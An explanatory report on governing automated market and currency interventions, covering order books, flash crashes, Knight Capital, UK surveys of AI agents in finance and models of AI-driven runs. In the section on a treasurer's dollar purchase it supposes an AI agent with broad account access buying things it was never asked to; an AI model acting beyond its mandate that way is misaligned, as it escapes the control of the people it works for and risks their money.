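# Can automated stabilisation of prices and currencies be governed without human sign-off?

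## What is an automated market intervention, and what does human sign-off mean?

An automated market intervention is a purchase, sale, trading halt or interest-rate change that software carries out when certain conditions are met, in order to steady a price. For example, a stock exchange's computers may suspend trading after a sharp fall, or a central bank's program may buy the national currency after it drops by a set amount. Human sign-off, or case-by-case approval, means that a named person must approve each action before it takes effect. Many governments still manage their currencies this way. In Japan, the reporters Kihara and Kajimoto explain, the finance minister gives the final order to intervene, and the Bank of Japan, the central bank, then trades as the government's agent.

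Other arrangements lie between these two. People can set limits beforehand, watch the software work, or inspect the results later. How useful each one is depends on how fast a price can move and why.

### How an order book sets a price

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers with sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book is a running list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. A trader who is willing to wait posts a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst acceptable price. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Traders commonly treat the midpoint between the bid and the ask as "the price". A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once with the best waiting orders on the other side.

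Gould and colleagues give a small example. Buyers are bidding for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48, while the cheapest seller asks $1.53. Someone now sells four lots at once. Two go at $1.50, one at $1.49 and the last at $1.48, so the seller gets $1.4925 on average. The best bid is now $1.48 and the midpoint has slipped from $1.515 to $1.505. Nobody need have changed their view of what the asset is worth; the order simply used up the better bids. If n(p) is the quantity that buyers bid for at price p, and b is the best bid, then a market sale of size ω leaves a new best bid of

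b′ = the highest price k at which n(k) + … + n(b) > ω.

The formula also accounts for liquidity, which *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) defines as the ease of buying or selling without a significant effect on the price. The running total passes ω almost immediately if there is a lot of volume bid near the best price, but if there is little, the same order pushes the price down a long way. Traders can also cancel waiting orders, so a book can empty without a single trade. Gould and colleagues also discuss resiliency, a term they take from the economist Kyle for how quickly prices recover from a random shock that carries no information. Prices in a very resilient market recover quickly by themselves, which leaves little for an intervention to do.

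In *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, describes what happens when an order book runs out of bids. Shortly after midnight in London, traders on one large platform exchanged about £252 million for dollars in eight seconds. Most of this was selling at whatever price was available, and the pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494. The spread hardly widened. Twenty-three seconds later, the pound was at $1.20 and the selling had exhausted the waiting bids on several platforms. Seven seconds after that, it touched $1.1491. This second part of the fall was much larger than the first but took place on lower volumes. By about 00:20, the price had settled about 2.2% below where it started.

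The BIS report puts the total fall at around 9%, while Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, put it at nearly 10%. Currencies trade on many separate platforms, some of which recorded lower prices than others, and the market has no single method for determining the low. Anyone who writes a rule such as "buy if the currency falls 3%" therefore has to specify whose price counts.

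### How a central bank supports its currency

A central bank intervenes by trading in this market, as other large traders do. To raise the price of its currency, it buys that currency with foreign money from its reserves. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York carries out American interventions at the direction of the Treasury or the Federal Reserve's policy committee. Its *Foreign Exchange Operations* describes how it buys dollars and sells the other currency to support the dollar, and does the reverse to weaken it.

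Strengthening a currency is harder than weakening it, because the authority must spend foreign reserves, which can run out. In *Theory of FX Interventions*, Lafarguette recalls the Asian crisis of 1997, when governments with too little foreign money left had to let their currencies fall. To weaken its currency, an authority needs only more of its own money, which Japan's finance ministry raises by issuing short-term bills.

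Intervention also affects the domestic money supply. Suppose a central bank sells $1 billion to commercial banks for 10 billion crowns, an imaginary home currency. The banks pay from their accounts at the central bank, so 10 billion crowns leave the banking system. Money becomes scarcer and short-term interest rates tend to rise, which may harm the economy. In a sterilised intervention, the central bank cancels this effect, for instance by buying 10 billion crowns of government bonds from the same banks, which restores their accounts to the earlier level. The central bank ends up with fewer dollars and more bonds, and the domestic money supply is unchanged.

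Lafarguette describes two channels through which a sterilised intervention can still move the exchange rate. First, it leaves investors with more foreign assets and fewer domestic ones, and if they do not regard the two as interchangeable, the relative price must shift. Second, investors infer something about the central bank's intentions from the purchase. Sterilisation can fall short in practice, since a country with a small bond market may not have enough bonds to buy or sell, and the offsetting trades can themselves attract or repel foreign capital.

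In *When Foreign Exchange Intervention Can Best Help Countries Navigate Shocks*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2024), economists at the International Monetary Fund, argue that officials should reserve intervention for large shocks, when the currency market has become illiquid, when a sharp fall would bankrupt firms that owe dollars, or when it would raise expectations of inflation. They warn that people who count on a rescue take more risk. Software can help detect illiquidity, because it can measure a spread or the depth of an order book within a second. The other two conditions depend on whether firms have insured their dollar debts and what households will come to expect of prices, and assessing these takes much slower evidence and a good deal of judgement.

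Japan's operations in summer 2026 are a large-scale example of intervention decided by people. The yen reached 163.99 to the dollar on 23 July, its weakest level in around 40 years, according to Xinhua's *Japan, U.S. intervened in currency market for 1st time in 15 years* (2026). On 30 July it gained nearly 5 yen in about 50 minutes before dropping back. The Business Times' *Japan says three-day intervention lifted yen in summer* puts Japan's purchases that day at a record 7.98 trillion yen. The United States joined on 31 July. At a cabinet meeting that day, a photographer captured the Treasury Secretary's notepad, where he had written the currency and the amount under "To Do", according to The Business Times' *‘Buy Japanese Yen (JPY) $5-10 bil’*. Japan's Ministry of Finance gives the total as 15.3993 trillion yen in *Foreign Exchange Intervention Operations* (2026). The yen strengthened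 to 152.89 to the dollar in early September but had weakened to around 158.30 by 9 November.

### Whose software intervenes

Trading firms run most of the software that affects a price from second to second. Strictly speaking, this software does not intervene, because its purpose is profit and any effect on stability is a by-product. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, earns the spread between the two prices and fills the order book in the process. When it withdraws, the book thins. On 3 January 2019 the Australian dollar fell 3% against the US dollar in about two minutes, in the quiet hours before Tokyo opened. In *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019), the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that some market-making programs switch off automatically in unusual conditions, and that retail brokers' systems add to the selling by liquidating customers'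 positions once losses pass a set level. Buy orders placed by people at banks and investment institutions may have stopped the fall and brought the programs back, though the Reserve Bank says its data are too limited to be sure.

An exchange intervenes by restricting trading, without buying anything. During the pound's fall in 2016, the Chicago futures exchange CME paused trading for ten seconds because prices had moved too far within two seconds. Its price floor then took effect, and after two minutes at the floor, CME halted trading for another two minutes. An exchange does this to keep trading orderly, but it can only control trading on its own platform, and the pound kept falling elsewhere.

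Public authorities have the widest aim, which is to stabilise a currency or a whole financial system, and they can use reserves or newly created money to do it. Lafarguette lists the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Russia as countries that in the past used software to intervene automatically on electronic trading platforms.

A software protocol is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Some protocols issue a token and try to hold it to a peg, a promised price such as one dollar, by creating tokens when the price is too high and removing them when it is too low. Their purpose is to stabilise only their own token. Depending on the design, there may be no official with authority to approve or stop a step.

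### Four positions for the human

Under **case-by-case approval**, nothing happens until a named person agrees. That person normally approves an operation as a whole. For example, a Japanese finance minister orders the purchase of yen and leaves the individual trades to the central bank's dealers. If every order in a market needed a signature, there would be very little trading.

With **approval of the rule in advance**, people agree on the conditions and limits, and the software then acts within them without further permission. The ten-second pause in Chicago worked this way.

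**Supervision with power to stop** lets the system act on its own while a person watches and can halt it. The usual tool is a kill switch, which cancels the system's outstanding orders and prevents it from sending more.

In **review afterwards**, people examine actions that have already taken effect and correct the system or its limits.

An institution can combine these positions, and many would want to. A central bank might approve a rule in January, have someone watch it every night and review its trades each month. The positions differ in when a person makes a judgement, and so in what that person can know. Someone who approves a rule in January has time to think but doesn't know what the market will look like on a particular night in June, while a supervisor that night can see what is happening but may have only seconds to understand it.

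### Fixed rules and learning systems

Approval in advance also depends on what kind of software people are approving. With a fixed rule, someone has written down the response to every input before the software runs. For example, a rule might buy $50 million if the currency has fallen 3% in ten minutes and the spread is at least five times its normal width, repeat the purchase every minute while the spread stays that wide, and stop at $500 million. A board member who has never programmed can work out the most this rule could spend in a night and can see its weaknesses. A fall of 2.9% triggers nothing, and traders who learn the threshold can position themselves around it, a danger that Lafarguette raises about simple triggers such as a 2% daily move.

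A learning system derives its response from data or from trial and error, and its designers never write that response out. Such systems range from modest statistical models to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with limited human direction. In a large system, the response may depend on millions of fitted numbers. The board can read what goal the designers set, which data they used and how the system did in tests, but not what the system will do on a night unlike any in the tests. Nights like 7 October 2016 are rare, so the test record is thinnest where the board most needs it. By signing, the board therefore expresses confidence in a track record, which is weaker than agreeing to a course of action. If the system goes on learning after the vote, the board has not examined the version that is running.

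The board can still constrain the learning system with a pre-trade control, an automatic check that blocks any order outside set limits. This enforces the $500 million cap whatever the model computes, but it doesn't ensure that the software spends the money at a sensible time.

The two kinds are less distinct than the definitions suggest. Lafarguette describes a rule he designed with Veyrune in 2021 whose trigger depends on the level of risk, so the central bank trades only at the extremes of the exchange rate's distribution. The threshold moves with the data, but people can still inspect the method. Fixed rules can also interact in ways their designers did not foresee, even when each rule is easy to understand.

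### A fall of 3% at night

In a hypothetical example, a medium-sized country's currency drops 3% against the dollar between 02:00 and 02:10 local time, with no obvious news. A large sale has hit a thin order book, brokers' systems are closing out their customers' positions, and several market-making programs have switched off. At 02:03 the futures exchange pauses trading for ten seconds. All of this happens without the central bank's approval, whatever arrangement the bank uses for its own interventions. The central bank's software can buy the currency in lots of $50 million, up to $500 million. Under the arrangements in the middle two rows of the table, it follows the fixed rule above.

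| Position | Before the night | 02:00 to 02:10 | From 02:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | The governor names an official who may approve purchases | The software raises an alarm at 02:04; the night dealer looks for news and telephones the official | The official decides, perhaps at 02:25; if the answer is yes, the purchases begin |
| Approval of the rule in advance | The board approves the trigger, the lot size and the cap | The software measures the fall and the spread | The software buys a lot each minute until the spread narrows or it reaches the cap; the board reads a report in the morning |
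| Supervision with power to stop | The board approves the system and appoints a night supervisor with a kill switch | The supervisor checks the news and the price feed | The software buys; the supervisor lets it run or halts it |
| Review afterwards | Managers install a system that chooses its own moments and amounts | The software may start buying at any point | Managers study the trades next day and change the limits, or switch the system off |

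The times in the first row are guesses, but reasonable ones for a chain of telephone calls in the middle of the night. If the price follows the course of the pound in 2016, most of the fall has reversed by 02:25 and the official is approving a purchase that is hardly needed. If the cause turns out to be real, say a government default that reaches the news at 02:20, the delay has saved up to $500 million of reserves that would have been spent on a hopeless defence. The yen's slide in 2026 lasted months, and a few hours of deliberation would have done Japan little harm. The delay is therefore a much stronger objection to sign-off in short failures of liquidity than in long declines.

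Under supervision, much depends on how fast the designers let the system trade. If it buys one lot a minute, the supervisor has a minute to think between purchases. The pound's fall from $1.24 to $1.20 took 19 seconds, which was too little time for anyone to read and weigh a headline. The person on duty may also be the wrong one to make the decision. The BIS report found that staff outside the pound's main trading hours had less experience of the currency and lower risk limits, and that this appears to have amplified the fall.

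A review afterwards can fix the system before the next night's trading, but it can seldom undo trades already made. Some parties to the 2016 trades did cancel them or revise their prices, often under private agreements. A central bank could not count on that, and would have to buy its dollars back at the market price by then.

If a learning system replaces the fixed rule, the second row changes most. The board can still set the cap but can no longer set the trigger. The software might begin at 02:03, wait until 02:30, or do nothing, and the supervisor in the third row would have no written threshold for telling a malfunction from a good decision.

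## What do AI systems already decide in markets and central banks?

By late 2026, AI agents had become common in British finance, but few had the authority to trade. The market-making programs, exchange halts and brokers' liquidation systems described earlier act without human approval, but they can run on fixed rules without AI. Figures for "AI adoption" are therefore a poor measure of how much trading happens without human approval, and they also combine systems that do very different jobs.

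### One purchase, handled three ways

Suppose a company treasurer decides to buy $300 million with euros between 10:00 and 15:00. To avoid pushing the price up with a single market order, the treasurer uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them out over time. The simplest version buys $5 million every five minutes, sixty times. A slightly better one buys more when the market is usually busier. If Q is the total and vᵢ is the usual trading volume in interval i, the program buys

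qᵢ = Q × vᵢ / (v₁ + … + v₆₀).

If 3% of the period's usual volume falls between 10:30 and 10:35, it buys $9 million in those five minutes. Both versions are fixed rules, so anyone with the table of usual volumes can work out every order the night before.

A machine-learning model could replace that table with forecasts that it revises during the day as orders arrive. The formula would stay the same, but nobody could calculate the 10:30 purchase in advance. The model could move purchases from one part of the day to another, but it couldn't change the total.

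An AI agent could take on more. Such agents are now often built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on a vast body of text to produce text. The treasurer might tell the agent only to buy the dollars cheaply by 15:00. The agent could read the news, find that an inflation figure is due at 13:30 and hold back half the order until then. If it had access to the company's other accounts, it could also buy something the treasurer never mentioned, unless a pre-trade control blocked the order.

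In each case, a person decided to buy $300 million. Deciding how to carry out a purchase is a much smaller power than deciding whether to make one. For a central bank defending its currency, deciding whether to buy is the intervention itself.

### What British firms let their agents do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published their fourth survey of AI use, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. The more detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

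Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by how much freedom the agents have. The last column below converts its percentages into approximate numbers of firms.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Firms out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that remain under human control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
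| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many firms must have agents at more than one level. Legal 500 reports that 80% of firms have agents of some kind, while Business Quarter reports that 80% have agents that support decisions. These can both be right if nearly every firm with agents uses at least one to support decisions.

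The second row matters more than the last because it shows that nearly half of the firms had already let an agent act on its own within limits. This is close to what the previous section called approval of the rule in advance. Most agents could still be advisers, since a bank may have a hundred agents that draft and summarise and one that acts. But case-by-case approval is no longer universal, even among cautious firms.

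Few of these actions are trades, however. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that firms willingly use agents for internal productivity, coding help and customer messages, but are reluctant to let them execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to do these things, even counting planned deployments, which is the survey's most useful figure on automated intervention.

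The 80% describes only the firms that filled in the long questionnaire, and these may be keener on AI than the rest. If none of the other 91 respondents had an agent, the share among all 196 would be 43%. The true share presumably lies between these two figures, though Legal 500 notes that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector. Counting firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a large bank. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. The importance of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents could therefore vary widely depending on which firms they are.

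Comparison with earlier years is harder still. Reported use of AI rose from 58% of respondents in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but Legal 500 cautions that both the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024. The surveys can't show whether autonomy has grown, because they measure it differently. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 55% of AI use cases in the 2024 survey involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% in the 2026 table is a share of firms, not use cases. A bank with two hundred advisory systems and one autonomous agent would count fully towards the 2026 figure but would barely affect the 2024 one.

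The value of a firm's approval also depends on what the firm knows about its own systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, and for such systems 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500. Checks on data risks before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. At meetings the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said that the usual way of validating a model, which relies on understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would not last as agents spread. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that the rise of agents also challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". This account may be accurate, though it comes from firms that would find lighter checks convenient.

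### Figures from elsewhere

Surveys in Hong Kong found much lower use of agents. The Securities and Futures Commission, the territory's markets regulator, questioned 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* ("Agentic AI sweeps the financial industry") reports that 30% (six groups) used agents and another 25% (five) were running pilots. The agents mostly retrieved information, drafted text, wrote software and handled routine operations, but some did trading-related work, a phrase that could cover anything from preparing a research note to sending an order. In a separate study, the research arm of Hong Kong's Academy of Finance found 13% of institutions using agents and 56% planning to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. Those institutions prioritised internal work such as checking customers' identities and detecting money laundering.

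This does not show that British firms are three or six times as advanced, because the word "agent" has no settled meaning. A survey that counts every assistant able to look up a document will produce a higher figure than one that counts only systems able to act. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* gives a similar warning about AI in general. It describes a global survey in which around 80% of financial firms were adopting AI, but with a wide gap between those at an early, experimental stage and those that had built it into the whole institution.

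### Agents built to trade

Researchers have gone much further in automating trading than most firms admit to going. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies, with searches running to the end of September 2026. It describes a trading agent as a loop in which the agent takes in prices, news and sometimes charts, retrieves records of its earlier decisions, reasons about what to do and issues an order. The agent then stores the outcome, which influences its next decision. One system, FinAgent, reads text and images and chooses trades in individual stocks. Another, TradingAgents, uses several agents with different roles, which together look for profitable trades, decide how much to buy and control the risk.

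Memory makes an agent harder to approve in advance, because the agent reads the record of its past trades before making the next one and can change its behaviour without any change to the underlying model. If a board froze the model on the day of its vote, the agent would still trade somewhat differently six months later, unless the board had also frozen the memory or cleared it regularly. Xia and colleagues also cover systems that rewrite their own strategy code.

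Of the 185 studies, 80 describe a system that issues tradable actions and put those actions through an eligible test. An agent in these 80 studies may not have traded with real money, because the test can be live trading, a simulation, a benchmark or a backtest, which uses historical prices to calculate what the agent would have earned.

Many of the tests also leave out details needed to judge whether a profit is real. Only 50 of the 80 studies report splitting their data by date so that no later data is used to build the system, and only 47 report explicit transaction costs. Suppose an agent trades once a day and gains 0.05% on each trade before costs. Over 250 trading days, that compounds to about 13%. If each trade costs 0.06%, the agent loses about 2.5% over the year, but a study that ignores costs would still report the 13% gain.

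Of the 80 studies, 48 report some control for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist today. An agent that chooses among today's large companies has an advantage no trader had at the time, because companies that went bankrupt are already excluded. Forty-seven studies specify how and when simulated orders go through. Studies that omit these details may still have handled them properly, but readers cannot check.

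LLMs are also hard to test on past markets. If a model learned from text written up to 2025, its training data probably includes accounts of how the markets of 2023 turned out. Testing it on 2023 prices may therefore measure its memory, even if the researchers kept their own trading data in strict date order. Live trading avoids this problem, as does testing only on dates after the model's training ended.

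Backtests have a more basic defect when the goal is to steady a price. They normally replay historical prices, which don't change in response to the agent's trades. This is tolerable for a small investor, whose orders hardly move the market, but a central bank intervenes in order to move it, and other traders respond. Prices from a night when nobody intervened can't show how far the bids would have recovered after a $50 million purchase, or whether sellers would have taken the money and kept selling. Xia and colleagues list market impact among the field's unsolved difficulties, along with delays and the way one invented fact can spread through an agent's later reasoning.

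The studies are good evidence that people can build agents that trade from start to finish without help, but weak evidence that such agents make money in real markets. They provide almost no evidence on whether an agent could stabilise a market. Published studies may also miss the best systems, because a firm with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret.

### Inside central banks

Central banks have adopted AI for office work on a large scale. The Bank of England's chief technology officer, Simon Bullers, has said that every member of staff has access to it. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to reach 5,000. Those figures don't show how much authority the agents have, since an agent that summarises meeting notes is counted the same as one that could move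 money. Regulators also use AI for supervision, which involves inspecting banks but no trading. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) includes a section on this use in Latin America.

Central banks automated some of the trading on their own account before the current generation of AI. The automatic Czech, Swiss and Russian interventions mentioned earlier could have run on a formula as simple as the treasurer's above, once officials had settled the amount and the conditions. These cases show that some authorities have been willing to let a machine place the orders, but not that any was willing to let it judge when the currency needed support.

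The Bank of England's work on AI agents that manage money is still at the simulation stage. Business Quarter reports that in Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the innovation arm of the BIS, researchers put agents in charge of portfolios in artificial markets and study how they behave. Unlike in a backtest, prices in a simulated market can respond to what the agents do, although the responses are only as realistic as the simulated traders.

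The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged in November 2026 that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions remained limited. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. A search of published sources found no authority that lets a learning system choose the timing or size of an intervention.

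## What can go wrong when automated trading outruns review?

The best-documented failures of automated trading came from simple programs that followed their code exactly. American investigators reconstructed two in detail, a market-wide crash in 2010 and the near-ruin of a single firm in 2012. Neither involved modern AI, but both show how much software can do before anyone understands what is happening. Researchers who study AI traders mostly ask whether learning systems would make such events more likely.

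### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Traders in American markets were already nervous that afternoon because of worries about European government debt. In September 2010, two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion early on the morning of the crash to $2.65 billion by 14:30.

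At 14:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Like the treasurer in the previous section, the company used an execution algorithm. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

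High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 and began selling them at 14:41, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds before 14:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund company's program counted all of these trades as volume, so it could sell another 2,430 contracts, which is 9% of 27,000.

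The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. That was far too short for anyone to find out what had happened, but some of the selling pressure eased and new buy orders arrived. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund company's program kept selling until about 14:51. The rise despite that selling suggests that the market had been short of buyers, and that few people had changed their minds about what American companies were worth. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have come in at those prices anyway.

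The pause covered one contract on one exchange, and many individual shares kept falling elsewhere, partly because of human review. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and decide whether to continue. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no genuine bids left. Market orders were then matched with placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the real price without expecting anyone to trade on them. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had cost about $40, traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made between 14:40 and 15:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 14:40 levels.

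People still disagree about the causes. A later study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) discuss in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, found that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash when they withdrew liquidity at the same time. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, as he had also done on the day of the crash. It is uncertain how much his orders contributed.

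The fund company had approved its rule in advance, but the rule lacked an obvious limit. An instruction to stop selling once the price fell 2% below its starting level would have stopped the program before the last and steepest seconds of the fall.

### The wrong code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In the summer of 2012 it wrote new code for its router, which split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Power Peg sent out small orders until it had filled the customer's large one. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares, and it never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

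In the days before 1 August, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened at 9:30, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. Without a working count, the program could not register that an order was complete, so it kept trading. Over about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

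Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran.

Knight's staff were supposed to be supervising its trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The firm's main risk monitor displayed its positions but raised no alarm, so staff had to spot the problem themselves. When staff did respond, they made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused orders on those servers to start Power Peg too.

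The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions built up evenly, the account passed that limit within the first second. A control that checked each order against the limit before sending it could therefore have kept the loss trivial, even if nobody understood the fault. People could not have approved each trade, because 4 million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second.

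### A model of a run

Investigators could explain both failures by reading the code and the trading records. A market full of AI investors might fail even when every program works as its owner intended, if each has good reason to sell before the others. Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, study this possibility with a model that Morris and Shin built to explain attacks on currencies.

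Each investor either stays or runs, which means selling assets or withdrawing funding. The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The system's resilience: the share of investors whose withdrawal is enough to cause a crisis |
| a | The share of investors who run |
| b | What an investor who stays receives if there is no crisis |
| c | What it costs to stay, such as the cost of financing the position |
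| μ | The fraction of investors that are AI systems |
| p | The probability that a person who tries to run gets out in time |
| θ* | The threshold: the system suffers a crisis if its resilience is below this level |

A crisis occurs when the share of investors who withdraw, a, is at least θ. If θ is 0.12, withdrawals by 12% of investors cause a crisis. An investor who runs gets zero, while one who stays gets b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is. The average payoff from staying is therefore b times the probability of no crisis, minus c, which is positive when that probability exceeds c/b. If c/b is 0.2, investors stay as long as they think the system has more than a 20% chance of surviving.

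Nobody observes θ exactly. Each investor has a private estimate with some error and runs if it falls below a cut-off. An investor exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates and, in this kind of model, should treat every level of withdrawals as equally likely.

Speed enters through p. AI investors who try to run always get out, but people succeed only with probability p, and a failed attempt has the same payoff as staying. If everyone tries to run, the share that succeeds is

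M = (1 − μ)p + μ.

Only successful withdrawals strain the system. The investor at the cut-off therefore regards every level of withdrawals between 0 and M as equally likely, and puts the chance that they stay below θ* at θ*/M. Running and staying are equally good at the cut-off, so θ*/M = c/b, which gives

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b = 0.2 and people get out half the time (p = 0.5). The last column applies the result to a system with resilience 0.12.

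| Share of AI investors (μ) | Largest possible withdrawal (M) | Threshold (θ*) | System with θ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Survives |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Suffers a crisis |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Suffers a crisis |

If resilience is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of a crisis doubles from 10% to 20% as AI replaces people.

Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI investors to estimate θ more accurately. This doesn't move the threshold, but it makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. In the all-AI market, the threshold is 0.20. If estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely, 10% of investors run at a resilience of 0.22 and the system survives. At 0.18, 30% run and it fails. If the largest error shrinks to 0.01, nobody runs at 0.22 and everyone runs at 0.18. A supervisor relying on early withdrawals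 would then have no warning before the run began.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula measures the effect of fast withdrawals, whether or not AI makes them. If every investor were human but had a telephone app that made withdrawal certain, p would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.20, the same as in the all-AI market.

It's also doubtful that AI investors would always manage to sell. Speed helps most when others are slower, and once everyone is fast, they compete for the same few bids. On 6 May 2010, the bids ran out within minutes. If only 60% of attempts to sell succeeded in an all-AI market, the threshold would be 0.12, barely higher than in the market of slow humans. In that case, the danger would be greatest while the market included both people and machines.

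The ratio c/b might also change. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that sophisticated AI might hedge better and support liquidity in difficult conditions. If that halved the cost of staying, c/b would fall to 0.1 and the all-AI threshold would be 0.10, cancelling the whole effect of speed. The model also has no bargain hunters, because its investors can leave or stay but cannot bring in new money. Yet buyers ended the fall in the E-mini and perhaps the Australian dollar's 2019 fall.

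Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It sets the payoff from running at zero, however many others have already sold. In a real sale the last sellers get the worst prices, which gives everyone a stronger reason to sell early. The formula also leaves out information that all investors share, which Danielsson and Uthemann argue separately can make a run self-fulfilling. If all investors watch the same accurate signal, each can expect the others to react to it, and the same level of resilience may then lead to either calm or a run. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to be prone to this because firms buy data from the same vendors and copy the most successful designs. The threshold formula therefore can't determine how dangerous herding is.

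The assumption of better estimates is weakest in a real crisis because, as Danielsson and Uthemann themselves write, every crisis differs in its details. Firms are still likely to give an AI system more authority because it does well at routine work. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce day-to-day price swings and make rare extreme ones worse. If they are right, a board that reviewed its system after a quiet year would find a good record and have little reason to tighten the limits.

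### AI investors in a fund-redemption game

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests AI investors in a simulated mutual fund. Each investor chooses whether to redeem, or take their money out, before the fund's investment matures. The reason to redeem early grows stronger as more of the others do so, and weaker as the investment's prospects improve. Everyone should redeem if the prospects are poor and stay if they are good. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor does best by doing what the others do.

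The experimenters compared two kinds of AI investor. Some used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running score for each action and usually picks the highest-scoring one. The others were LLMs, which received a description of the situation and reasoned about it in text. The experimenters also varied whether the investment could default and whether investors knew its prospects exactly.

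| Condition | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects known, no default risk | Switch together from redeeming to staying at a sharp threshold | Act together when prospects are clearly poor or good; split in between |
| Default possible | Redeem too often, even when prospects are good | Behave much as they do without default risk |
| Each investor has a slightly different estimate of the prospects | Some keep redeeming when staying would be better for the group | Redeem close to the threshold that theory predicts |

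Anand and colleagues explain the excessive redemptions by the "hot stove effect", the tendency to avoid anything that has once hurt. The following made-up numbers show how it works. Redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing the fifth time, an average of 1.2. After each round in which it stays, the program updates its score Q for staying:

new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (payoff − old Q).

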